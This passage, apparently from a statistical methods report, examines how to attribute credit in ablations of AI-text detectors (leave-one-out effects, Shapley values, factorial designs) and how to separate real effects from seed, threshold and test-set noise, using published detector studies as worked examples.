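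The leave-one-out effects are 0.0205 for Binoculars, 0.6716 − 0.6340 = 0.0376 for RoBERTa and 0.6716 − 0.5765 = 0.0951 for the text features. All three are positive, so a reader who saw only a table of removals would have reason to think that every component contributes to robustness. The table would not include the score of the text features alone, which is 0.6682, only 0.0034 below the full system.

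Calculating Shapley values requires a score for the system with no components, and Shportko and Verbitsky had no reason to test one. If *e* is that score, the value for Binoculars is

φ(B) = ⅓(0.5533 − *e*) + ⅙(−0.0829) + ⅙(−0.0342) + ⅓(0.0205) = 0.1718 − *e*/3.

The same calculation gives 0.2334 − *e*/3 for RoBERTa and 0.2665 − *e*/3 for the text features. Three choices of *e* give these results:

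| Score chosen for the empty system | B | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1718 | 0.2334 | 0.2665 |
| 0.5 (random guessing) | 0.0051 | 0.0667 | 0.0998 |
| 0.667 (always answering "AI") | −0.0505 | 0.0111 | 0.0443 |

Changing *e* shifts all three values by the same amount, so the ranking and the gaps between components stay the same. But the shares of the credit change, with Binoculars getting about a quarter in the first row, 3% in the second and a negative amount in the third. A statement that a component "accounts for 26% of the robustness" would therefore depend on the choice of *e*, which has nothing to do with the component. The gaps are safer to report because the text features lead RoBERTa by 0.033 and Binoculars by 0.095 for any *e*.

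On unattacked texts, the Shapley values are 0.2788 for Binoculars, 0.2639 for the text features and 0.2633 for RoBERTa, each minus *e*/3. Binoculars thus falls from first to last when the texts are paraphrased. This fits Shportko and Verbitsky's finding that combinations with Binoculars lose the most under attack. They also conclude that the best detectors did worst against paraphrasing, but that describes the drop in score, since the full system has the highest F1 in both columns.

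### Checking the numbers behind the credit

These calculations depend on the seven scores, and the scores for paraphrased texts have several weaknesses. One is that their interpretation depends on which F1 was used. If AI is the positive class, a program that always answers "AI" gets 201 hits, 201 false alarms and no misses, for an F1 of 402/603 = 0.667. Five of the seven combinations score lower than that, and the full system scores only 0.005 higher.

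A detector with a low F1 can still be useful. One that catches 45% of AI texts and flags 5% of human ones has an F1 of 0.60, yet it is far more useful than a program that flags every text. But F1 can rise just because a combination flags more texts. Shportko and Verbitsky don't compare the combinations at the same false positive rate, so some of the apparent effects of Binoculars may come from a change in how readily the random forest labels texts as AI.

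The other common version, macro F1, averages the F1 scores obtained with AI and with human as the positive class. Always answering "AI" would then score only 0.333, well below all seven combinations. Using 0.333 as the empty system's score would change the Shapley value for Binoculars from −0.051 to 0.061. The paper doesn't specify which version it uses, but it compares its unattacked score with the leaderboard of a shared competition, which suggests that it may follow the competition's definition.

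The two columns also appear to come from different test sets. The unattacked scores seem to use the competition's full test set of about 73,000 texts, while the paraphrased scores use 402 texts drawn from it. The difference between the columns therefore reflects the choice of texts, and possibly the balance of classes, as well as the paraphrasing. Scoring the same 402 texts before the attack would have isolated the effect of paraphrasing. Comparisons within the paraphrased column don't have this problem.

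Binoculars needs no training, and there is no sign that RoBERTa was trained more than once. The paper implies, but doesn't state, that each combination got a new random forest. A forest fitted to all three components and then given only one could do badly for the reasons Singh and colleagues found in their image detector.

The paper's appendix gives different scores for two combinations: 0.6368 instead of 0.6511 for T and R, and 0.6202 instead of 0.6340 for T and B. These scores leave every sign and the Shapley ranking unchanged, but they raise the gain from adding Binoculars last, from 0.0205 to 0.0348. Because the two versions differ this much, and none of the 21 pairwise tests passes the paper's own significance level, the table is more useful as an illustration of how credit depends on context than as evidence of what Binoculars does.

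### Components that need each other

Removals can also give a component too much credit. *Fight Poison with Poison* (Duan, Zhou and Li, 2026) presents REACT, a detector of AI text that learns from as few as 32 labelled texts. During training, an attacker model rewrites the texts to make them look human, and the detector learns to recognise the rewrites. For each rewrite, the attacker retrieves the most human-looking texts from a growing pool as examples to imitate, and the most machine-looking ones as examples to avoid. A contrastive loss, an extra term in the detector's training, pulls its internal representations of a text and its rewrite together if they share a label and pushes them apart otherwise.

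Duan and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly detected AI texts that the detector misses after an attack, averaged over four attacks. Without retrieval, a fixed prompt asks the attacker for human-looking rewrites. On RAID, the hardest of the four datasets, the results were:

| Version | Attack success, all four training sizes | Attack success, 128 and 256 training texts |
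|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa classifier | Not reported | 36.96% |
| REACT without contrastive loss | 56.39% | 34.47% |
| REACT without retrieval | 65.71% | 61.72% |
| Full REACT | 22.89% | 18.52% |

Removing retrieval raises attack success by an average of 43 points over all training sizes, and removing the contrastive loss raises it by 34. The plain classifier's published average of 36.96% covers only the two larger training sizes, because Duan and colleagues left out attack results for any detector that classified less than 75% of unattacked texts correctly. Comparing the incomplete versions with that average therefore doesn't show that they are much worse than no REACT at all.

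The right-hand column compares all four versions on the same two sizes. There, the full system outperforms the plain classifier by 18 points, while the two removals lower performance by 43 and 16 points. These drops total 59 points, more than three times REACT's advantage. For the redundant stages at the start of this section, the drops totaled less than a fifth of the full system's advantage.

The version without retrieval is also 25 points worse than the plain classifier. Training on rewrites from a fixed prompt seems to have done harm on this dataset, so much of retrieval's 43-point gain comes from preventing damage that the rest of REACT would otherwise cause. A builder who adds retrieval to a plain classifier therefore can't expect the same gain. But on the other three datasets, the version without retrieval resisted attacks better than the plain classifier did. On SemEval, for example,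 attacks succeeded 14.83% of the time against the version without retrieval and 25.03% of the time against the plain classifier.

Duan and colleagues conclude that retrieval and the contrastive loss complement each other. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't test a version with fixed-prompt rewrites and no contrastive loss. Without that version, it is impossible to calculate the interaction or tell whether the poor rewrites did harm on their own or only in combination with the contrastive loss. The attack success rate also doesn't measure false alarms.

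### Components that can stand in for each other

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) shows the opposite pattern. Its detector combines DeBERTa, a language model that reads the text, with 30 measurements from eight categories. The detector was trained on one collection of human and ChatGPT texts and tested on M4, a benchmark with five kinds of text and eight generators. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on AI texts and its accuracy on human texts.

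| Feature category | Balanced accuracy with only this category | Loss when only this category is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 83.15% | 1.65 points |
| Coherence | 82.94% | Not reported |
| Repetition | 81.73% | Not reported |
| Perplexity (how predictable the words are) | 80.81% | 0.79 points |
| Vocabulary | Not reported | 1.52 points |
| Stylometric (such as punctuation and pronouns) | Not reported | 1.04 points |

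With all eight feature categories, the detector's balanced accuracy averaged 83.15% over five seeds, the same as with readability alone. In another comparison in the study, the full detector scored 84.50%. The other seven categories together therefore add between 0 and 1.35 percentage points to the accuracy achieved with readability alone. The study concludes that readability and vocabulary are the most critical categories, but no category seems critical when the others are there to replace it.

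Redundancy between the categories is one possible explanation for the small losses from removing a single category. Another is that DeBERTa, which seems to have been kept in every variant, supplies nearly all the accuracy. The study doesn't report DeBERTa's score without any features. If it were 78%, a single category would add 3 to 5 points, and the small losses would be a sign of redundancy. If it were 83%, the features would add almost nothing in any combination. The study does report that adding all the features to BERT, an older language model, raised balanced accuracy from 79.6% to 81.9%. If DeBERTa benefits about as much, the eight categories share only 2 or 3 points, and the ordinary variation between seeds is about 1 point.

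The study kept the decision threshold fixed, so the variants have different false positive rates. The detector misclassifies 10% of human texts when readability is the only category and 28% when perplexity is. Balanced accuracy accounts for both false positives and false negatives, but the categories might rank differently at the same false positive rate. It is also unclear whether the study retrained the detector for each variant. If it didn't, retraining might make the loss in accuracy even smaller.

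### The order of the steps

Many papers present their ablation as a series of additions that ends with the full system. *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for NeuroStat, a detector with two branches that use the same language model. The semantic branch uses the model's internal representation of the text, and the statistical branch uses the probability of each successive word. A gate strengthens the statistical branch's signals according to how predictable the text is overall. Li and colleagues tested the components on MOSAIC, their benchmark of 36 ways to disguise AI text. The scores are AUROC in percent, where 50 is equivalent to guessing.

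| System | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|
| Semantic branch only | 74.9 |
| Statistical branch only | 74.6 |
| Both branches | 78.8 |
| Both branches and the gate | 83.4 |

If the semantic branch is added first, it scores 24.9 points above guessing, the statistical branch then adds 3.9, and the gate adds 4.6. In this order, the statistical branch looks like a minor addition, less valuable than the gate. If the statistical branch is added first, it scores 24.6 points above guessing, and the semantic branch looks minor instead, adding 4.2 before the gate adds 4.6. Shapley values average each branch's contribution over both orders. For the two branches without the gate, they are 14.6 for the semantic branch and 14.3 for the statistical one, so the two deserve about equal credit.

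The branches' contributions differ more when the attacks are separated. Against synonym swaps that manipulate word probabilities, adding the statistical branch to the semantic one raises AUROC by 6.2 points, while adding the semantic branch to the statistical one raises it by 0.2. Against repeated translation, the statistical branch adds 2.4 points and the semantic branch adds 9.4. The single-branch scores are all multiples of 0.5, unlike most of the other scores, so they may be rounded and the smallest differences mean little. Even so, each branch covers attacks on which the other is weak, which the average hides.

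The gate acts on the statistical branch, so it can only be added after that branch. But it doesn't need the semantic branch, and testing the gate with the statistical branch alone would show whether its 4.6-point gain depends on having both branches. Li and colleagues did replace the gate with several alternatives. The best, a standard method called FiLM that also lets one signal rescale another, scored 82.1, so most of the gain is available without their particular design.

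Li and colleagues also tested two extra loss terms, a contrastive loss and a penalty on overlap between the branches, in a small factorial design covering all four combinations. They used MIRAGE, a benchmark without deliberate attacks. The scores below are for human texts that an AI had polished.

| Loss terms added to the basic one | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8859 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.9179 |
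| Overlap penalty | 0.9129 |
| Both | 0.9576 |

The two loss terms complement each other only modestly. Their individual gains of 0.0320 and 0.0270 add up to 0.0590, and the combined gain is 0.0717, so the interaction is 0.9576 − 0.9179 − 0.9129 + 0.8859 = 0.0127. Li and colleagues describe the combined effect as far greater than the individual gains. It is more than twice as large as either one, but two independent gains of similar size would also add up to roughly double. These results come from a single seed and don't show whether the terms complement each other under attack.

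The four scores also make the steps harder to interpret. With neither loss term, the full architecture scores 0.8859, below the 0.8990 that the semantic branch alone scores on the same texts. The second branch and the gate may therefore be of little use without the loss terms. One of those terms, the overlap penalty, requires two branches. If Li and colleagues switched it on when they added the statistical branch, that step also includes the penalty's effect.

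### When there are too many combinations

Testing every combination is practical for three components but not for ten, which would need 1,024 systems and several seeds for each. A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset in which each component is present in half the systems. With ten components, 16 systems are enough to estimate each component's average effect if the components do not interact. A suitable set of 32 systems keeps the average effects separate from interactions between pairs of components.

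The paraphrasing scores show what can go wrong with too small a fraction. Half of the eight combinations of three components would be four systems, such as B, R, T and the full system. The average effect of Binoculars is then the difference between the two systems with it and the two without:

(0.5533 + 0.6716)/2 − (0.6594 + 0.6682)/2 = −0.051.

With all eight combinations and a score of 0.5 for the empty system, the effect is only −0.011. The four chosen systems include Binoculars exactly when RoBERTa and the text features are both present or both absent, so a calculation from those four can't separate the effect of Binoculars from the interaction between the other two.

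Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, use a different shortcut for programs that solve logic, planning and optimisation problems. These programs have dozens of settings, and automatic tuning may change many of them at once. To find out which changes matter, Fawcett and Hoos start from the default settings and try each change separately. They keep the best one, try each remaining change on top of it, and continue until they reach the tuned version. With *k* changes, this takes at most

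*k* + (*k* − 1) + … + 1 = *k*(*k* + 1)/2

tests after the starting version. For 25 changes that is 325 tests, compared with more than 33 million combinations. In all five cases they studied, between one and four changes, out of 26 to 76 settings, accounted for over 95% of the improvement.

This ablation path adds components one at a time, but the results determine the order. For the paraphrasing scores, it starts with the text features at 0.6682. Adding RoBERTa lowers the score to 0.6511, and then adding Binoculars raises it to 0.6716. The path requires scores from six of the seven systems. A builder who stopped when the score first fell would keep only the text features.

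Because the method picks the best single change at each step, it can miss two changes that help only together. Fawcett and Hoos therefore also run it in the opposite direction, from the tuned version to the default. For a detector, that means starting with the full system and repeatedly removing the component whose removal reduces robustness least. If two components are redundant, removing the first has little effect, but removing the second then causes a large drop. A table of single removals would not show that drop.

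Fawcett and Hoos save time by dropping a candidate as soon as a statistical test shows it is worse than the others. Biedenkapp, Lindauer and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates*, replace many of the test runs with predictions from a regression model built from results collected during tuning. This made the analysis 33 to 14,727 times faster. Both methods probably save less time for a retrained detector. Most of the time goes to training, which has to finish before the first test run, and few builders have enough trained variants to fit a reliable regression model.

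### Averages over systems nobody would deploy

The main objection to Shapley values is that they include so many incomplete systems. Fawcett and Hoos raise a similar objection to methods that average a setting's importance over all possible configurations, because many of those configurations are unlikely to perform well and the average may not apply to any particular good one.

A Shapley value averages the gain from adding a component over every order in which the components can be added. A component is equally likely to come at any position, so the leave-one-out effect, which is the gain from joining last, has a weight of 1/*k*. With ten components, that is a tenth of the weight, and the other nine tenths go to gains measured in systems that lack at least one other component. For the paraphrasing detector, which has three components, a third of the weight goes to a comparison with an empty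 system that doesn't exist.

Some of these systems may also behave in ways unrelated to the finished detector. REACT without retrieval did worse on RAID than a plain classifier, and no one would deploy it there. A Shapley value would still include the gain from adding retrieval to it. The leave-one-out effect is the right measure for deciding whether to drop a component from a finished detector, because every other comparison involves a detector that isn't being considered.

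The case for averaging is stronger when other people want to reuse a component. They will add it to detectors with different parts, where its effect may differ greatly from its effect in the full system. If Binoculars helps one combination and hurts two others, that is useful to know before adding it to a fourth. But the average doesn't show this, and it covers only combinations of the components that one team chose.

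A reasonable compromise is to start from the simplest detector someone would run, such as the bare classifier in the invented example, and to average only over combinations that work. This avoids inventing a score for an empty system. With two or three additions, a paper can also report the scores of all four or eight combinations, so that readers can calculate the credit that fits their own decision.

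## Telling an effect from noise

In the invented detector, removing the feature branch lowers detection of texts with look-alike letters from 78% to 74%. That drop might have been 1 or 7 points if the builder had tested on different attacked texts, set the thresholds on different human texts or trained with different seeds, so it is an uncertain estimate of what the branch contributes. These three sources of error need different remedies.

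| Source of error | What reduces it | Standard error in a typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of attacked texts | More attacked texts | 0.9 points of TPR, for 1,200 texts and a TPR of 90% |
| Choice of human texts that set the threshold | More human texts | 0.3 points of FPR, for 1,000 texts and an FPR of 1% |
| Random choices in training | More training runs | 1.7 points of TPR, for three runs with a standard deviation of 3 points |

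The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the average that many repetitions would give. If every run faces the same attacked texts, the errors from test texts and training combine roughly as

standard error² = *s*²/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs, *k* the number of runs, *p* the TPR and *n* the number of attacked texts. With the values in the table, the total is 1.9 points. Ten times as many attacked texts would lower it only to 1.8, while three more training runs would lower it to 1.5. A larger test set is usually the cheaper purchase, but here it hardly helps.

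Training can easily be a larger source of error than sampling. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points on its 1,000-item benchmark. Rerunning the same training recipe with only the seed changed produced roughly twice as much variation.

### How many attacked texts

Suppose the full system catches 91% of attacked texts and a variant catches 89%. The builder wants a difference this large to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The builder also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If each variant gets its own sample of texts, the number per variant is

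*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 7.84 × 0.1798 / 0.0004 ≈ 3,500.

Testing both on the same texts takes far fewer, because a text that both catch or both miss can't contribute to the difference. If they disagree on a share *q* of the texts and their rates differ by *d*,

*n* = 7.84 × (*q* − *d*²) / *d*².

With disagreement on 6% of texts, this gives about 1,200. Halving the difference to 1 point would roughly quadruple either number.

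McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is the standard test for such paired results. Here is how 1,200 texts might divide:

| | Variant catches | Variant misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full system catches | 1,044 | 48 |
| Full system misses | 24 | 84 |

If the two systems were equally good, each of the 72 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

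(48 − 24)² / (48 + 24) = 8.0.

Values above 3.84 are significant at 5%, and chance would produce a value of 8.0 or more only about 0.5% of the time. A builder who ignored the pairing and treated the same results as two separate samples would get a probability of about 10% and miss the difference. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer. Under an adaptive attack the two systems face different attacked texts, but the builder can still pair the results by original text.

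McNemar's test compares two trained models, not two designs. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that judges statements about images. Two of its training runs each got 3.9% of 1,000 test items wrong, but they disagreed on 17 items. Across twelve runs, the system judged 6.2% of items correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. The paper attributes these changes to the seed alone, although the runs also used four sizes of training set. Some disagreements between a full system and a variant may therefore come from the seed rather than the missing component.

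Changing the seed can even reverse the direction of an effect, so a single run may show an improvement that other runs contradict. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines language models that train on their own answers, including a method in which the model learns from whichever answer it gives most often. With this method, training with one seed gained 20 of the same 175 problems and lost 11, for a net gain of 9. Two other seeds produced net losses. One gained 19 problems and lost 29, and the other gained 18 and lost 24.

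*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds to an existing method for judging claims that one medical imaging model beats another. Its simulations show that such claims then need stronger evidence.

### A threshold that rests on ten texts

A threshold for 1% FPR set on 1,000 human texts depends on the ten with the highest scores. The standard error of the resulting FPR is

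√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) = 0.0031, or about 0.3 points.

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Interpolating between the thresholds tabulated at the start suggests that the invented detector's TPR on unattacked texts is about 82% at the lower rate and 93% at the higher one. Using 10,000 human texts would reduce the standard error to 0.1 points, because the threshold would then depend on a hundred texts. Adding more attacked texts would not narrow this range.

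Using the same human texts for every variant cancels only some of this error, because different variants may give their highest scores to different texts.

The threshold can also magnify small differences between training runs. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written Kazakh. Its fine-tuned classifier gives AI texts probabilities that cluster just below 1, and some human texts score in the same band, so the threshold for a low FPR can fall within that band. Across three seeds of the same training recipe, TPR ranged from 89.3% to 99.8%. When the training data also included altered scripts, TPR ranged from 32.4% to 99.7%.

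With one seed per version, the measured effect of removing the altered scripts could have been anything from a loss of 67 points to a gain of 10. Averaging the probabilities from the three seeds gave 98.8% without the altered scripts and 99.7% with them. The study uses such averages throughout, which makes the scores steadier. But the scores are for three models combined, and an operator who runs only one can't expect the same reliability.

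AUROC can hide this instability. *TRACE* (2026) trained a detector of unsafe chatbot output with three seeds. On one chatbot's answers in one test collection, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0008 across seeds, while the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 averaged 6.1% with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. All three runs reused one trained component, so results might vary more if the whole detector were retrained. Resetting the threshold for each run would remove part of the variation in FPR.

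### How large a difference between runs must be

If both the full system and the variant have *k* runs and the standard deviation between runs is *s*, the standard error of the difference in their averages is *s*√(2/*k*). For three runs each and a standard deviation of 3 points, that is 2.45 points. With so few runs the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. Student's *t* distribution, which allows for this, gives 2.78. The difference must therefore reach

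2.78 × 2.45 = 6.8 points

to be significant at 5%. A true effect of exactly that size would still pass the test only about half the time. In the invented detector, removing input cleaning costs 8 points against fixed look-alike letters and removing the feature branch costs 4, so three seeds could support a claim about the cleaning but not one about the branch.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy. Jordan then split the test images in half. The top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage came mostly from suiting particular test images. After removing this effect, Jordan estimated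 a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs, compared with 0.15 on the test set.

For two classes, and on the assumption that the share of runs choosing a class matches how often that class is correct, Jordan derived a simple formula for the variation that comes from the test set:

variance between runs ≈ error rate / (2 × number of test examples).

With a 10% error rate on 1,000 texts, runs of equal quality would still show a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a measured standard deviation of 3 points would mostly reflect real differences between runs. An attack could easily break the formula's assumption, so the formula is more useful for the unattacked column of an ablation table than for the attacked one.

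### Why robustness varies more than accuracy

Training rewards a detector for being right on texts like its training data, and builders usually choose settings by a score on similar texts. Many different solutions can do equally well on such texts. One run of the invented classifier might rely on common words and another on sentence structure. Both could catch 86% of unattacked texts, but look-alike letters would hurt the first run far more, since they change the words but not the structure. Ordinary training doesn't favour the sturdier solution, so which one a run learns may depend on the seed.

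McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how far such runs can diverge. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

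They then tested the models on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. One group swaps subject and object, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only checks for shared words gets these wrong. The models' accuracy on this group ranged from 0% to 66%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. In an ablation with three seeds per variant, removing a component would have to change accuracy by about 39 points for the effect to be significant on this test.

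The variation between runs depended heavily on the type of sentence. When the swap involved a passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", every run scored between 0% and 4%. Runs also agreed closely on most examples where the shortcut gives the right answer. A small standard deviation on an attacked test may therefore mean only that every run fails, so readers need the average to interpret it.

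*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 models, those that used grammar and those that matched words lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. This fits the idea that chance early in training can lead to quite different solutions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the seed differed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on about 300 million images. The table compares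 their results with those of McCoy and of Jordan, who also trained 1,000 smaller classifiers on ImageNet.

| Study and model | Runs | Standard deviation, ordinary test | Standard deviation, changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, BERT | 100 | Under 0.5 points | 17 points (subject and object swapped) |
| D'Amour and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.1 points | 2.4 points (pixelated photographs) |
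| D'Amour and colleagues, BiT | 30 | 0.1 points | 1.9 points (low contrast) |
| Jordan, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 0.03 points | 0.26 points (sketches) |

Only Jordan's figures exclude the variation due to the test set. The last column shows tests on which the runs varied a lot. They varied less on others, such as brightened photographs, where the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only 0.3 points.

D'Amour and colleagues also found little correlation between a run's score on ordinary photographs and its scores on corrupted ones, or between its scores on different corruptions. A builder therefore can't use ordinary accuracy to pick the most robust run, and a standard deviation measured under one attack doesn't apply to another.

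Newer work with other models supports these experiments, which are several years old. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) varied both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. With 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. In a smaller experiment with seven pretraining seeds, it accounted for 89.9%. Large differences remained even among pretrained models with almost the same error on held-out text.

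Most builders download one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning, so their error bars apply only to that model. To claim that a component works for detectors in general, they would need to test it on several pretrained models.

Ordinary accuracy isn't always stable either. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds on standard language tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.3 points on QQP (variance 0.07) and about 4.3 points on RTE (variance 18.22), which has only about 2,500 examples. The AI-text detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) had a standard deviation of 0.75 points in balanced accuracy over five seeds. Builders have to measure the variation in their own detector, separately for each test.

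### Which choices to vary between runs

A seed usually controls the starting weights and the order of the training data, but other choices are just as arbitrary. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied several of these sources of randomness one at a time on five tasks, with 200 training runs for each source. Choosing a different sample of data for training and testing caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and changing the data order or repeating the search for good settings each had about the same effect as changing the starting weights.

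They recommend varying as many of these choices as possible. Runs that share the same data split and settings also share whatever luck came with them, and averaging can't remove it. If the average correlation between runs is ρ,

variance of the average = *s*²/*k* + [(*k* − 1)/*k*] × ρ*s*².

If runs have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the standard error of their mean is 2.2 points for three runs and 1.7 points for a hundred. A hundred independent runs would reduce it to 0.3 points. In tests by Bouthillier and colleagues, averaging any number of runs that varied only the starting weights was never more precise than averaging about two fully independent runs.

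A hundred runs with a new search for settings each time took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for a hundred runs that shared one search. Of the faster options, varying everything except the settings worked best. For a detector, a practical plan is to draw a new data split for each run and use it for all the variants, then do the same with the human texts used to set the threshold and any random choices in the attack. This keeps the comparison within each run fair, and the average no longer depends on a single split.

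### What a shared seed does and doesn't pair

Builders often give the full system and a variant the same seed so that luck affects both equally. A shared seed can give them the same data split and text order, and the same starting weights in the parts they share. But a seed starts a sequence of random numbers, and if the full system uses some of them to set up its feature branch, all its later random choices will differ from the variant's. Using separate seeds for the data split, the text order and the weights avoids this problem.

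Giving two training runs the same seed may not remove the random differences between them. Jordan repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between runs as changing the seed, although the result depended on how long training lasted.

Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing runs by seed whenever in doubt. Sharing seeds does no harm, but with few runs a paired test can be less sensitive than an unpaired one. With three seeds, the paired test estimates the scatter from only three differences, and its critical t value rises from 2.78 to 4.30. If the standard deviation is 3 points and the scores of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, the mean difference must reach 7.5 points to be significant, instead of 6.8. The paired test is more sensitive only if the correlation is above about 0.58 with three seeds, or about 0.14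 with ten.

### Many comparisons and the best of them

A table that compares the full system with five variants on four test sets contains 20 comparisons. If no component had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at 5% would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each comparison must then be significant at 0.25%, which raises the required difference in the three-seed example from 6.8 points to about 17. Few components have effects that large. It is usually better to name one or two main comparisons before training, correct only for those, and present the rest of the table as exploratory.

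Picking the best variant by its test score also overstates how good that variant is. Suppose five variants are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The top score will be 2.3 points too high on average, because the builder has picked the luckiest variant. The builder can avoid this by choosing a variant on validation texts and then testing it once on fresh texts.

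A detector of prompt injections in email shows several of these problems together. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) added two components to a text classifier and fixed rules. Stage verifiers predict how far an attack would get, such as whether it would make the email assistant use a tool. Action and context checks look for conflicts between the user's request and instructions in the email.

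A strict threshold was set with the help of NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless texts containing words typical of attacks. The texts were split into three parts, which were rotated between training, setting the threshold and testing. The table shows the average F1 over five benchmarks, with the standard deviation over the three rotations.

| Variant, strict threshold | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Text and rules only | 0.281 ± 0.149 |
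| All stage verifiers | 0.348 ± 0.096 |
| Action and context checks only | 0.386 ± 0.024 |
| Selected stage verifiers, with the checks | 0.400 ± 0.057 |
| All stage verifiers, with the checks | 0.406 ± 0.057 |

The best two variants differ by 0.006 in F1. If the rotations were independent, the difference would have to reach about 0.13 to be significant at 5%. Hashmi and colleagues call the difference small relative to the variability. Adding all the stage verifiers to the action and context checks raises F1 by 0.020, with a standard error of about 0.036, so the table doesn't show that the verifiers help once the checks are in place. Adding the checks to the verifiers raises F1 by 0.058, with a standard error of about 0.064, which is also inconclusive. A paired comparison might be clearer because all variants used the same rotations, but it needs the score from each rotation.

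The average also obscures a large effect on one benchmark, BIPIA, where adding the checks to the verifiers raised F1 from 0.183 to 0.732. That gain alone would raise the average over five benchmarks by 0.11. The average rose by only 0.058, so F1 on the other four probably fell by an average of about 0.06.

Much of the variability probably comes from the threshold. Each rotation leaves 113 NotInject texts for setting it, so an FPR of 1% or 2% corresponds to one or two texts. When the threshold was instead chosen to maximize F1 on validation data, the standard deviation for the version with all stage verifiers fell from 0.096 to 0.003. Training also contributes, since five seeds on a single rotation gave the version with selected verifiers an F1 of 0.411 ± 0.067. The measured false positive rates are uncertain too. The version with selected verifiers flagged 8 of the 339 harmless texts, or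 2.36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02% to 4.60%.

They chose the final configuration from these test results, so 0.406 is probably a little too high. If the top three variants were equally good and their averages had independent errors with a standard error of 0.033, the best average would be about 0.03 too high. That is much smaller than the detector's 0.19 lead over the strongest of the five published detectors they tested, which scored 0.216. So the evidence that their detector beats the others is stronger than the evidence about which of its parts are responsible.

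### Dividing a fixed number of runs

Suppose a builder can do 30 training runs and the standard deviation between runs is 3 points. The table shows how large a difference from the full system must be to be significant at the 5% level, without correction for multiple comparisons.

| Systems, including the full one | Seeds for each | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 12.9 points |
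| 10 | 3 | 6.8 points |
| 6 | 5 | 4.4 points |
| 3 | 10 | 2.8 points |

Testing fifteen systems twice would reveal only components with very large effects. Six systems with five seeds each is a better choice if the builder expects effects of around 5 points. The variants to drop are those whose results wouldn't change any decision or claim. Bouthillier and colleagues set a higher standard, asking that one design beat the other in at least 75% of paired runs. They calculate that this takes 29 runs of each design to keep both false alarms and misses at 5%. Few builders of large detectors can run that many. But in the same researchers' simulations, comparisons based on single runs missed about 75% of real improvements and indicated an improvement about 10% of the time when there was none.

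Every comparison includes the full system, so it is worth running more often than the variants. With five variants, ten runs of the full system and four of each variant give a standard error of 1.8 points for each difference, compared with 1.9 for five runs of each, including the full system.

A builder who doesn't know which components matter can start with one run of each of ten systems, then spend the remaining 20 runs on the full system and the three most interesting variants, with five new seeds for each. The final comparison should leave out the first ten runs, because chance results in those runs influenced which variants the builder chose. The initial screening can also miss an important component, since one worth 5 points would look useless or harmful about 12% of the time.

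A factorial design estimates average effects more efficiently than single removals do. With four components, running all 16 combinations twice takes 32 runs, and because every run helps to estimate every component's effect, an average effect of 2.2 points would be significant. Testing the full system and four single removals with six seeds each takes 30 runs, and a difference would have to reach 3.9 points to be significant. But the factorial design includes only two runs of the full system and two of each single removal, so single removals are the better choice for a builder who mainly wants to know whether to drop a component from the finished detector.

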